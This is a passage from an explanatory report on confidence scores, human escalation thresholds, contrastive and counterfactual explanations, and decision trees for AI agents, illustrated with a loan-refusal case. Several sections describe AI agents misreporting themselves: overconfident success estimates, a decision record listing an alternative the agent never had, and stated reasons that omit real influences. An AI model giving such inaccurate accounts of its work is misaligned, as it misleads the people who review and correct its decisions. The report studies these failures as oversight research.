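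The lender could remove the calibration error on these 200 decisions by replacing every 0.9 with 0.74 and every 0.6 with 0.58. The scores would then match the actual accuracy, but they would be no more useful for finding the wrong decisions, because the cases would stay in the same order. An agent that is right 66% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.66 is also perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help a reviewer choose which cases to check.

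Researchers measure this second quality, discrimination, with the AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The lender's agent has an AUROC of 0.59 both before and after the correction.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. It splits into three parts:

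Brier score = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability error is calculated like the calibration gap, but with squared differences instead of absolute ones. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of the bins differs from the overall accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy. For the 200 decisions, the Brier score is 0.013 − 0.006 + 0.224 = 0.231. An agent that always reported a confidence of 0.66 would score slightly better, at 0.224.

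Alves and Vermeersch found the same conflict in real data. Their model, which has 2 billion parameters, answered 10,705 test questions, almost all about a passage supplied with the question. The model's scores for its own answers had an ECE of only 0.07, but their AUROC was close to chance. The trained estimator, which read the model's internal state, had a much worse ECE of 0.22 but an AUROC of about 0.88. The estimator is far more useful for deciding which answers to check, and rescaling could correct its calibration. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.80 when averaged over the answer alone, but 0.64 when averaged over the whole output. These figures come from one small model and mostly one kind of question, and the trained estimator transferred only modestly to other datasets.

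### Many steps

An agent's record may give a confidence for each step. Multiplying these gives the run's chance of success if the confidences are accurate, the steps are independent and the run needs every step to be right. For example, a run of 20 such steps, each with a 0.98 chance of being right, has a 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, chance of success.

Agents' steps are rarely independent, because an early mistake, such as opening the wrong person's credit file, usually spoils later steps too. In the extreme case where all 20 steps fail together or not at all, the run succeeds 98% of the time. If no two errors ever fall in the same run, it succeeds only 60% of the time. All three cases have perfectly calibrated steps, so step confidences alone cannot determine the confidence for the run. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, Lin and colleagues give the exact relation:

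P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Multiplying the accuracy of each step underestimated how often the model Qwen3.5-9B avoided errors in simulated household tasks, where a planning program could judge whether each step had moved the agent further from its goal. The calculation gave a 49% chance of completing the first 20 steps without an error, but 62% of runs did so. Over 50 steps, it gave a 14% chance, but 27% of runs had no errors.

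Multiplying stated confidences can also overstate confidence in the whole chain, because small overstatements compound. In a separate test with chains of four questions, calibration errors rose from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains. Other methods use the last step's confidence, the average or the lowest, as *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) proposes estimating one figure from the whole run.

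### How well agents predict their own success

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly find agents overconfident. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic 500 software repair tasks and asked them after every tool call to estimate their probability of success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Models that reasoned before answering gave no better estimates than the others.

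In another experiment, the researchers let models accept or decline paid coding jobs, earning $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure. They chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many jobs they could not do. Some models, including the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, became more selective after seeing their failures. A loan agent normally gets no such feedback, because nobody tells it which refusals were wrong.

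Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 harder programming tasks. After each attempt, a second agent built on the same model inspected the finished code and estimated the chance that it worked. In a variant, the instructions told the second agent to look for bugs first:

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate | ECE | ECE, looking for bugs | AUROC |
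|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.55 |

Looking for bugs improved calibration for all three models, but GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad code. Simply rescaling its original estimates would have worked better, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01. Estimates from agents that had seen only the task separated successes from failures slightly better than those from agents that had seen the finished code, but with 100 tasks, that difference could be due to chance. The tasks were hard enough that most attempts failed, which leaves more room for overconfidence than routine loan applications would.

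Confidence estimates made during a run are also unreliable. On long search tasks, *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports an average confidence of 77% at the halfway point, against an actual success rate of 31%. By the end, confidence had fallen to 65% and the expected calibration error had fallen from 0.46 to 0.34. Lin and colleagues found that averaging over all steps can hide such errors. On 300 questions that required looking up several facts, Qwen2.5-32B was underconfident by 17 percentage points at the first step and overconfident by 32 at the sixth, while its overall calibration error was a moderate 0.125. In the household tasks, the number of steps taken so far predicted failure better than Qwen3.5-9B's own forecast (AUROC 0.76 against 0.53), because runs that are going badly tend to take more steps.

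*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of agent tasks. Calibration was noticeably better in the newer models, especially Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on tasks that mixed web browsing, files and reasoning, where some of the latest models did worse than older ones.

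Models still differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried in other material. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to judge an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either did not predict whether the answer was right or tended to be higher for wrong answers. One possible cause cited in the paper is that training a model to imitate text tends to leave it calibrated, while training it for rewards encourages overconfidence.

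### Sending doubtful cases to a person

The main practical use of a confidence figure is to decide which cases a person should review. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the best threshold from two costs. If the agent acts with a probability p of being right, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of an error. Review has a fixed cost. Acting is therefore cheaper when

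p > 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error)

If a review costs the lender $30 and a wrong decision costs $150, a review saves money when the agent's confidence is below 0.8. For the 200 decisions above, this rule sends the 100 cases at 0.6 to loan officers and lets the agent decide the 100 cases at 0.9. The lender expects the agent to make 10 errors, for a total cost of $4,500, compared with $6,000 for reviewing everything. But the agent makes 26 errors, so the total is $6,900. The 0.8 threshold is right for calibrated scores, but with these scores, reviewing every case would have cost less.

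The formula also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) warns that passing a case to a person does not guarantee a better decision. If loan officers get 10% of the difficult cases wrong, each review effectively costs $45 and the threshold falls to 0.7. (How a displayed confidence figure affects the reviewers is a separate question.)

A threshold can also be too cautious. In *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a system that classified defects in industrial surfaces sent every case with a confidence below 0.90 to a person. These were 237 of the 270 cases (88%), and the system had misclassified only two of them. Both errors scored below 0.60, as did 12 correct cases, so a threshold of 0.60 would have caught both errors with 14 reviews. Nobody could have been sure of that in advance, and two errors are too few to set a threshold by. But the system was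 right in all 223 cases between 0.60 and 0.90, which suggests that its scores were much too low.

Some confidence scores vary too little for any threshold to be useful. In Alves and Vermeersch's test, the model's scores for its own 10,705 answers took only eight values. If a loan agent reports 0.9 for nearly every application, a threshold of 0.85 automates almost all decisions and one of 0.95 automates almost none.

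When an agent chooses whether to act or escalate, the threshold it uses is hard to predict. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and let them act or escalate, using records of real decisions that included loan approvals. GPT-5-mini escalated more than half the time only when the accuracy was below about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so whenever it was below about 91%. The researchers then told two models that an error cost four times as much as a review, which makes 75% the right threshold. With little or no reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 64% of the time and GPT-5-mini 76%. With more reasoning, these figures were 79% and 87%. A lender could avoid this source of error by having ordinary software compare the accuracy estimate with the threshold.

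DecisionRules tells its customers that no threshold suits every use. An operator can set one by choosing a target accuracy for the automated decisions and finding the score that achieves it on a sample of checked cases. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* adds a statistical guarantee, so that the operator can state a maximum error rate for automated decisions and how certain that maximum is. The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the sample, so the operator should check a fresh sample whenever it changes the model or starts to receive different kinds of cases.

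The check also has to come before any irreversible action. For the loan agent, that means before it sends the letter, but in a longer run the damage may start much earlier. In the household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B made its first error about a third of the way through a run on average, and its stated confidence in that step averaged 0.86. Only 10% of the runs with an error succeeded.

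## Alternatives considered and paths not taken

The decision record for the loan lists one rejected alternative, a smaller loan. Someone who reads that entry might have three different questions:

- Which options did the system weigh? A list answers this, preferably with a score for each option.
- Why did it choose this option over that one? A contrastive explanation gives the reasons that separate the actual decision from a particular alternative, known as the foil. An applicant might ask why the lender refused the loan instead of passing the case to a loan officer.
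- What change in the facts would have altered the outcome? A counterfactual explanation answers this, for example by stating that the lender would have approved the loan if debt payments had been 40% of income.

*Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) summarises the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that every explanation is contrastive, meaning that it explains why one thing happened rather than another, even if the question doesn't name the alternative. But a system can answer a contrastive question about an option it never considered. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) describes how planning software can justify a step in its plan by working out a new plan without that step and showing that it is worse. The comparison is sound, but the software may have produced the second plan only because somebody asked.

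### Options with scores

Software that chooses by scoring its options can log the scores, which answers the first question completely. An example is WHY, a program that explains the decisions of an indoor robot. Korpan, Epstein and colleagues (2017), in *WHY*, connected it to a navigator that works in two stages. Fixed rules first order or veto certain moves, for instance to avoid walls. A set of heuristics called Advisors then gives each remaining move between 0 and 10 points, and the robot takes the move with the highest total. The paper works through this case:

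| Advisor's aim | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get close to the target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Stay away from obstacles | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Use well-travelled areas | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Go somewhere unfamiliar | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 |

The robot takes move 4. If a companion asks why it didn't take move 2, WHY first adjusts each Advisor's scores for their average and spread. The first two Advisors both gave move 4 a 10, but the first Advisor's 10 means more because it gave every other move 0 or 1. WHY then mentions only the Advisors that clearly favoured one of the two moves. The resulting answer is that move 2 would have led somewhere new, but the robot felt slightly more strongly about move 4, which leads closer to the target.

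In simulation, the robot travelled to 230 destinations and made 107,902 decisions, and WHY needed about 2.5 milliseconds per explanation. The Advisors disagreed strongly in 67% of the decisions they settled. WHY explains the same scores that determined the move, so it cannot invent an alternative. Its wording is less exact, because Korpan and colleagues set the cut-offs for phrases such as "slightly more" by inspecting thousands of decisions. They had not yet tested the explanations on people.

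### Contrastive answers from goals and rules

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent acts on explicit goals, plans and beliefs about the world. Its programmers arrange the possible plans in a tree, with conditions on the branches. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses this tree to explain why an agent did one thing rather than another.

In his example, an agent can get coffee from a kitchen, which requires a staff card, from a colleague's office if she is in, or from a shop if it has money. It starts by fetching its own card. A full explanation of this action has six parts:

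- it wants kitchen coffee
- it has its own card
- a staff card is available
- the colleague is out
- it prefers its own card to someone else's
- it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee

If the question is why the agent didn't fetch someone else's card, only two parts of the explanation remain, that the agent has its own card and that it prefers to use that one. The program finds where the paths to the two actions separate in the tree and drops the goals and conditions that both paths share. It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions, assuming that someone puzzled by an earlier action would have asked about that one.

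The preference is the weakest part of the answer. When two options were available, the program infers that the agent valued the chosen one more, which only restates the choice unless the programmers also recorded what makes one option better.

Winikoff compared the two kinds of explanation on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once full explanations had more than about ten parts, they kept growing, but the median contrastive explanation stayed about the same length. He then showed people three scenarios with a pancake-making robot and three with search-and-rescue drones. Each person received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. After he removed inattentive and inconsistent participants, 104 of 161 remained:

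| Median trust, from 1 to 5 | Contrastive | Full | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.33 |
| Search-and-rescue drones | 3.67 | 3.17 | 3.5 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives the two medians for full explanations in the opposite order. Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones for both systems, but trust with either kind did not differ significantly from trust with no explanation. In two scenarios, people with full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people with none. Ratings of the explanations' quality and level of detail did not differ. When participants saw both side by side, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two, with no clear preference in the others.

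One of the scenarios suggests why preferences varied. A robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and its contrastive explanation is that it has a spatula, which explains why it didn't toss the pancake. A person who wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment needed to know that the first side was ready, which only the full explanation mentioned. Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil, the alternative they have in mind. The systems in the study were trustworthy, so more trust was appropriate, but the results cannot show whether contrastive explanations help people notice a bad decision.

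The explanation for the loan refusal depends just as much on the foil, the outcome that the refusal is compared with. Suppose the lender refers applicants with debt payments between 40% and 42% of income to a loan officer. This applicant's payments were 46% of income, so the lender refused the loan instead of approving it because they were over 40%, and instead of referring it because they were over 42%. An applicant who hears only the first reason will not learn that reducing the payments to 42% would have been enough for a referral to a loan officer.

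### The smallest change that alters the outcome

The standard method for counterfactual explanations comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. If x stands for the facts of the case, f for the model and y′ for the desired output, the method looks for altered facts x′ that solve

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

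The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and the second measures the distance between the altered facts and the real ones. Software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. The result is the smallest change that produces the desired outcome, and the applicant can understand it without knowing how the model works.

What counts as smallest depends on d. Wachter and colleagues suggest

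d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, measures how far people's values for fact k typically lie from the median. A change therefore counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. This measure also tends to change only a few facts, which keeps the explanation short.

For example, suppose another lender scores the same applicant by adding three points per missed payment to the debt percentage, and approves scores of 46 or less. The applicant scores 46 + 2 × 3 = 52. Either reducing debt payments to 40% or having no missed payments would lower the score to 46. If the MAD is 8 points for debt and 1 for missed payments, the distances are 6/8 = 0.75 and 2/1 = 2, so the explanation is based on lower debt payments. Without the scaling, the distances are 6 and 2, so the explanation is based on the missed payments, which the applicant can no longer change.

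Wachter and colleagues had similar trouble with real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, then searched for changes to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the unscaled distance gave a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. The scaled distance left the grade average at 2.7 but raised the exam score to 34.9. The method also suggested fractional and negative values for race until the researchers restricted it to the two values in the data. Its suggestions for both Black students in the example then included changing their race to white, which showed that the model depended on race.

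### Many answers and impossible advice

A single case usually has many valid counterfactuals. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) ran ten counterfactual algorithms on one refused credit applicant and got ten widely varying sets of advice, so a lender could choose whichever suited it. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a lender who tells a woman that she needed €10,000 more income and two more years of work, without mentioning that being male would also have been enough.

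Catching such a lender is hard even with full access to the stated procedure and its code. In one test by Hinns and colleagues, the provider claimed to prefer explanations that changed the fewest facts but secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor would have found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, and only eight of the first 100 explanations were worse than the stated rule allowed. A provider can also look at the candidate explanations first and then announce a rule that ranks its favourite best. Hinns and colleagues therefore trust standard, reproducible procedures more than detection afterwards.

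Giving applicants several counterfactuals leaves less room for such choices. Wachter and colleagues recommended this themselves, and *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reviews methods for producing varied sets. But each additional counterfactual reveals more about the model, as Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. Lenders that want to keep their models secret are therefore unlikely to cooperate.

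Software can exclude impossible changes, such as becoming younger. But Barocas and colleagues point out that people cannot change one fact at a time. A loan applicant who follows advice to earn more by taking a better-paid job also resets their length of employment, and the lender may refuse again. An applicant who waits for a raise also builds up a longer period of employment, so they need a smaller increase than the advice states. To account for this, the software would need a causal model of how the facts affect each other. Wachter and colleagues chose not to use one because accurate causal models are difficult to build and applicants can use simple counterfactuals to look for errors in their data.

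Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, doubt that counterfactuals are much use for finding errors. They distinguish recourse, getting a better decision next time, from contesting the decision already made. If the credit bureau has mixed up two people's debts, an applicant advised to reduce debt payments to 40% gets accurate information about the model but doesn't learn that the 46% figure belongs to someone else. Huang and Grote suggest letting applicants test their own counterfactuals a limited number of times. An applicant could enter the correct debts, or change only their gender, and see whether the decision changes. The limit would make it harder to reconstruct the lender's model.

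### Rerunning an agent from a saved step

Wachter's formula assumes that the same facts always produce the same output. A language-model agent's decisions can vary between runs, so a counterfactual about it has to state how often each outcome follows. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) restores the agent's state at a chosen step, makes one change, lets the agent continue many times and reports the share of each outcome with a confidence interval. The change can be asking for the same decision again, forcing a different action, replacing a tool's result, editing the agent's history or swapping the model. Other researchers use narrower versions. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from an agent's search results, and *CausalFlow* (2026) looks for the smallest replacement of a step that turns a failure into a success.

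Agents sometimes do better on a second attempt even when nothing has changed. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) controls for this. It replaces one action in a failed run and lets the agent continue five times, then does the same with the original action as a placebo and subtracts the placebo's success rate. The paper uses this method to test how well 13 models could choose the replacement action for 62 failed runs in a simulated back office. Grok 4.7 scored highest, raising the success rate by 51 percentage points more than the placebo, but the differences between models were not statistically significant.

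The saved state also has to be complete. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested this in a simulated environment with tools that failed at random and a fixed program in place of a language model. Copies restored from the same saved state agreed with each other in all 24 test cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and adding it made every copy match the original. A lender that compared its copies only with each other would miss this kind of fault.

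Choosing the step is difficult as well. The loan agent's first model call only decides to fetch the credit file, but rerunning from there also repeats the later call that decides on the loan, so the outcome may change for reasons unrelated to the first call. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows that, in a simulated four-step chain, a step with no influence can appear exactly as important as the decisive one. Reusing the original random numbers in the later steps solves this problem, but in about one run in ten the decisive step then shows no effect because its direct and indirect effects cancel out.

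Shah blames the latest step where redoing the decision still changes the outcome significantly. In Mahale's chain, that rule picks the step that carried out the decision, while Mahale's own measure usually picks the step that supplied the decisive fact. Both answers are defensible, so a failure report should state which question it answers. Both papers tested these methods only on artificial cases with known causes, so neither method has yet been shown to work on real agents.

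### The loan agent at a saved step

Suppose the lender saves the agent's state just before the third model call, when it has read the credit file and the policy but has not decided. The decision tool accepts three answers: refuse, approve or refer to a loan officer. The lender disconnects the real tool and runs four versions of the case 100 times each, with these invented results:

| Version of the case | Refuse | Refer | Approve |
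|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 84 | 14 | 2 |
| Missed payments removed | 81 | 15 | 4 |
| Debt payments reduced to 38% | 7 | 62 | 31 |
| Both changes | 1 | 8 | 91 |

The first row is the placebo. It also shows that an applicant with an identical file would reach a loan officer about one time in seven, which no record of the original run could reveal.

Removing only the missed payments makes little difference. The drop from 84 to 81 could easily be chance, though 100 runs are too few to rule out a real drop of ten points. Lowering the debts nearly eliminates refusals, but most cases then go to a loan officer, so a letter stating that the lender would have approved the loan with debts at 38% would usually be wrong. Approval becomes likely only with both changes, so an engineer who tested one fact at a time might have concluded that the missed payments didn't matter.

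The table also gives two contrastive explanations. The debts are the main reason the agent refused the loan instead of referring it. Once the debts are low enough, the missed payments are the main reason it refers the case instead of approving it.

### Alternatives a model may have invented

In this example, the decision record lists a smaller loan as an alternative the agent considered and rejected. The decision tool had no such option, so the agent could not have offered one. Ordinary software can catch this kind of mistake by comparing the listed alternatives with the available actions. It could also flag that the record omits referral, which the agent chose in 14 of the 100 unchanged runs.

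Checking whether the agent weighed an available option is much harder. Reruns show what the agent might have done, not what it considered. The agent could weigh an option and reject it every time, so an alternative that never appears in the reruns is not necessarily made up.

No published test seems to measure how often models invent alternatives. The experiments with planted facts, described in the section on reasons stated in words, show that models leave out things that influenced them, not whether they add options that played no part. *Project Ariadne* (2026) has the closest method, which replaces one step of an agent's written reasoning with a contradictory one and reruns the agent from there. If the lender reversed the agent's remark that a smaller loan wouldn't help, the lender could find out whether the remark affected the decision, but not whether the model had compared the options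 before writing it.

If the model lists alternatives after the refusal, the list may be only what Rosenfeld and Richardson call a justification. This is an argument that a decision is right, and it need not be connected to how the system reached that decision.

A lender that needs a reliable list of options could have ordinary software present the three options to the model, ask it to score each one, and carry out the highest-scoring one. The log would then contain every option the agent could choose and the scores that determined the choice, much like the robot's table of moves, but it still would not show why the model gave referral a 3.

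## Explicit decision trees

A decision tree shows how a decision was reached, provided that ordinary software uses the tree to make it. A log of scored options, by contrast, leaves the scores unexplained. A tree starts with one test, the root. Each answer leads along a branch to another test or to a leaf, which gives the outcome. Anyone who knows the facts of a case can follow the same path as the software and see where the other branches lead.

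People write some trees by hand. The invented lender's policy, which limits debt payments to 40% of income, is a tree with one test. A hand-written tree can follow a policy exactly, but it doesn't estimate how likely an applicant is to default. Software can learn a tree from past cases, and each leaf then includes a count of each outcome among the cases that reached it.

### How software learns a tree

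Suppose the lender wants to replace its fixed limit with a tree learned from 670 past loans, 57 of which ended in default. The software looks for the yes-or-no test that best separates the borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid. CART, a common method from 1984, scores each group of borrowers by its Gini impurity:

G = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

Here p is the share of the group that defaulted. G is the probability that two random draws from the group give different outcomes. It is 0 if everybody repaid and reaches its maximum of 0.5 if half defaulted. For each possible test, the software averages the impurity of the two resulting groups, weighted by their size:

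| First test | Defaults if yes | Defaults if no | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | – | 0.156 |
| Debt payments above 40% of income? | 45 of 270 | 12 of 400 | 0.147 |
| Two or more missed payments? | 42 of 320 | 15 of 350 | 0.152 |

The debt test has the lowest average impurity, so it becomes the root. Real software would also try other thresholds, such as 35% or 43%. The software then repeats the search within each group. Among the 270 borrowers with high debts, the test on missed payments lowers the impurity from 0.278 to 0.249. Among the other 400, it doesn't lower the impurity, because 6 of 200 borrowers defaulted on each side, so the software stops there. Developers usually also set a maximum depth or a minimum number of cases per leaf.

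This method is greedy, meaning that it takes the best test available at each point and never revises earlier choices. A test that looks worse at the root can sometimes lead to a better tree. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites comparisons in which greedy trees were on average 1 to 2 percentage points less accurate than the best possible trees, and up to 10 points less accurate on some datasets. Finding the best tree is slow because the number of possible trees grows exponentially with depth. The paper's program searches thoroughly near the root, where a poor choice matters most, and greedily near the leaves. It is over 100 times faster than earlier programs that search for the best tree, with almost no loss of accuracy.

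### Reading the loan tree

The finished tree has two tests and three leaves. The lender refuses a loan if the default rate at the leaf is above 15%:

```
Debt payments above 40% of income?
├─ no:  12 of 400 defaulted (3%)              approve
└─ yes: two or more missed payments?
        ├─ no:   9 of 150 defaulted (6%)      approve
        └─ yes: 36 of 120 defaulted (30%)     refuse
```

The 15% limit depends on how much the lender can gain or lose on a loan. A lender that earns $1,500 on each repaid loan and loses $8,500 on each default breaks even when 15% of borrowers default.

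The applicant, with debt payments of 46% and two missed payments, reaches the bottom leaf. The path to that leaf gives the reason for the refusal, which is debt payments above 40% together with at least two missed payments. The confidence estimate is the leaf's default rate of 30%, with a 95% interval of about 23% to 39%. It is the estimated probability that a borrower at this leaf defaults, not the probability that the refusal is right. Of the 120 borrowers at this leaf, 84 repaid their loans.

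The interval covers only the uncertainty from having 120 cases. It is entirely above 15%, and the intervals for the other leaves (3% to 11% and 2% to 5%) are entirely below 15%, so sampling error alone probably doesn't affect any of the three decisions. But the rates will be poorly calibrated if new applicants differ from past borrowers. The records also include only people who received a loan. The lender may have made some of those 120 loans because the borrowers had valuable homes, in which case 30% may be too low for other applicants.

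The tree also shows the two other paths, either of which would have led to approval. With debt payments of 40% or less, the applicant would have reached the 3% leaf, and with fewer than two missed payments, the 6% leaf. These paths already contain the counterfactuals, so no separate search is needed. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves that every minimal answer to "why not a different outcome?" corresponds to one of the tree's other paths, so software can quickly list all such answers.

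These alternatives describe what the lender's software would do, not what causes default. The software chose its tests because they helped separate past borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid, whatever the reason for the difference. For example, people with low debts may default less often because they have steadier jobs. An applicant who pays off a credit card with money borrowed from a relative would move from the 30% leaf to the 3% leaf without becoming a safer borrower.

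### Large trees and unnecessary tests

A person can easily check a tree with three leaves, but some trees are far larger. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, extracted trees from neural networks that control drones. Each tree had about 1,800 tests, with at most 15 on any path. A reader could follow one path but could not work out from the whole tree how the drone generally behaves.

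Babbar and colleagues cite two studies in which people found trees with fewer leaves easier to understand. One of the studies also found that, for the same number of leaves, deep trees were easier to understand than shallow ones. A developer who wants a readable tree should therefore limit the number of leaves before limiting the depth.

Even a short path can include tests that do not matter. For example, a borrower might have debt payments of 45% and one missed payment. The path to approval includes both facts, but the debt payments are irrelevant because this lender approves anyone with fewer than two missed payments. Izza and colleagues call a path redundant if some of its tests could have gone either way without changing the outcome, given the other facts on the path.

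For some rules, any decision tree provably has paths with more tests than are needed to explain the decision. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs. A tree has to test the signs one after another, so an applicant who has only the last sign tested gets a path with ten tests, although that one sign is enough for a refusal.

Redundant paths are also common in practice. In a tree that Izza and colleagues learned from lending data, 73% of the 23 paths were redundant, and on average a quarter of the tests in those paths were unnecessary. For German credit data, 38% of 13 paths were redundant. Even in published trees from programs that search for the best small tree, 55% to 75% of the paths were redundant. A lender that copies the whole path into a refusal letter may therefore lead an applicant to fix something that makes no difference. Izza and colleagues provide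 fast algorithms that remove the unnecessary tests.

### Small leaves and unstable trees

Each extra test splits the cases at a leaf into smaller groups. If 3 of 10 past borrowers at a leaf defaulted, the rate is again 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 60%, so the lender could no longer be confident that the true rate was above its 15% limit. A leaf where none of eight borrowers defaulted would show a risk of zero, but eight cases are too few to support that estimate.

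The rates in small leaves can also be misleading because the software picks tests that make the groups in its data look different, and some of those differences are due to chance. The lender should therefore recalculate the rates on loans that the software did not use to build the tree. Farooq and Iqbal did the equivalent with 20,000 fresh examples, but these were spread over about 1,800 leaves, an average of 11 per leaf, so the figures for individual leaves are rough even with a large dataset.

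Small changes in the data can also produce a different tree. Suppose that five of the 57 defaulters, who had high debts and fewer than two missed payments, had instead had lower debts and two missed payments. The test on missed payments would then have the lower impurity and become the root. Every applicant here would still get the same decision, although some would get it by a different path. In a larger tree, a new root changes the searches below it, and decisions can change too. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) lists this instability as one of the two main drawbacks of trees, along with poor handling of missing data. If the credit file has no debt figure, the software cannot get past the debt test at the root unless somebody has decided what it should do.

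Many different trees may also fit the same data almost equally well. Researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish et al., 2026) presents a program that finds almost all of these trees with far less time and memory than earlier methods. The lender's tree still accurately describes how its software decided, but the lender could have used a different tree that fit the data about as well. An applicant might reasonably ask whether an equally accurate tree would have approved the loan. The lender can also benefit from this choice, for example by picking a tree that doesn't use a questionable fact.

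### Do readable models cost accuracy?

Rudin argues that readable models usually don make many more mistakes than complex ones, and some broad comparisons support her. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a more recent comparison by Kruschel and colleagues found strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between readability and accuracy. That comparison concentrated on generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each fact.

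Single trees often do worse than methods that combine many trees, such as XGBoost. *Talking Trees* (Yakushev, Shutova et al., 2025) compared methods on 17 small datasets, including the German credit data. On the credit data, a carefully tuned CART tree had an AUROC of 0.700 and XGBoost had 0.788. AUROC measures here how well a method separates good borrowers from bad ones. Guessing gives 0.5, so the tree achieved only about 70% of XGBoost's improvement over guessing.

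The same pattern appears in *XNNTab* (2025), where XGBoost beat single trees on all seven datasets, by 0.015 to 0.190 in F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 prediction tasks, got its best results by combining many models of different kinds, and such combinations are even harder to read.

Both sides can be right because trees aren't the only readable models. On one of the XNNTab datasets, the tree was 0.071 behind XGBoost, but logistic regression was only 0.015 behind. A lender that rejects trees as inaccurate may find a readable scoring formula that is nearly as good as XGBoost, although the formula won't show alternative paths as a tree does.

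The size of the gap also depends on the task. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which readable models were slightly less accurate than opaque ones. It also describes a study of public-policy settings that found no direct trade-off and found that readable models were not inherently more explainable. Billa and colleagues tested seven readable methods on 79 yes-or-no prediction datasets. They found no stable ranking and could not reliably predict from a dataset's characteristics which method would do best. Methods designed to produce small models took significantly longer to train.

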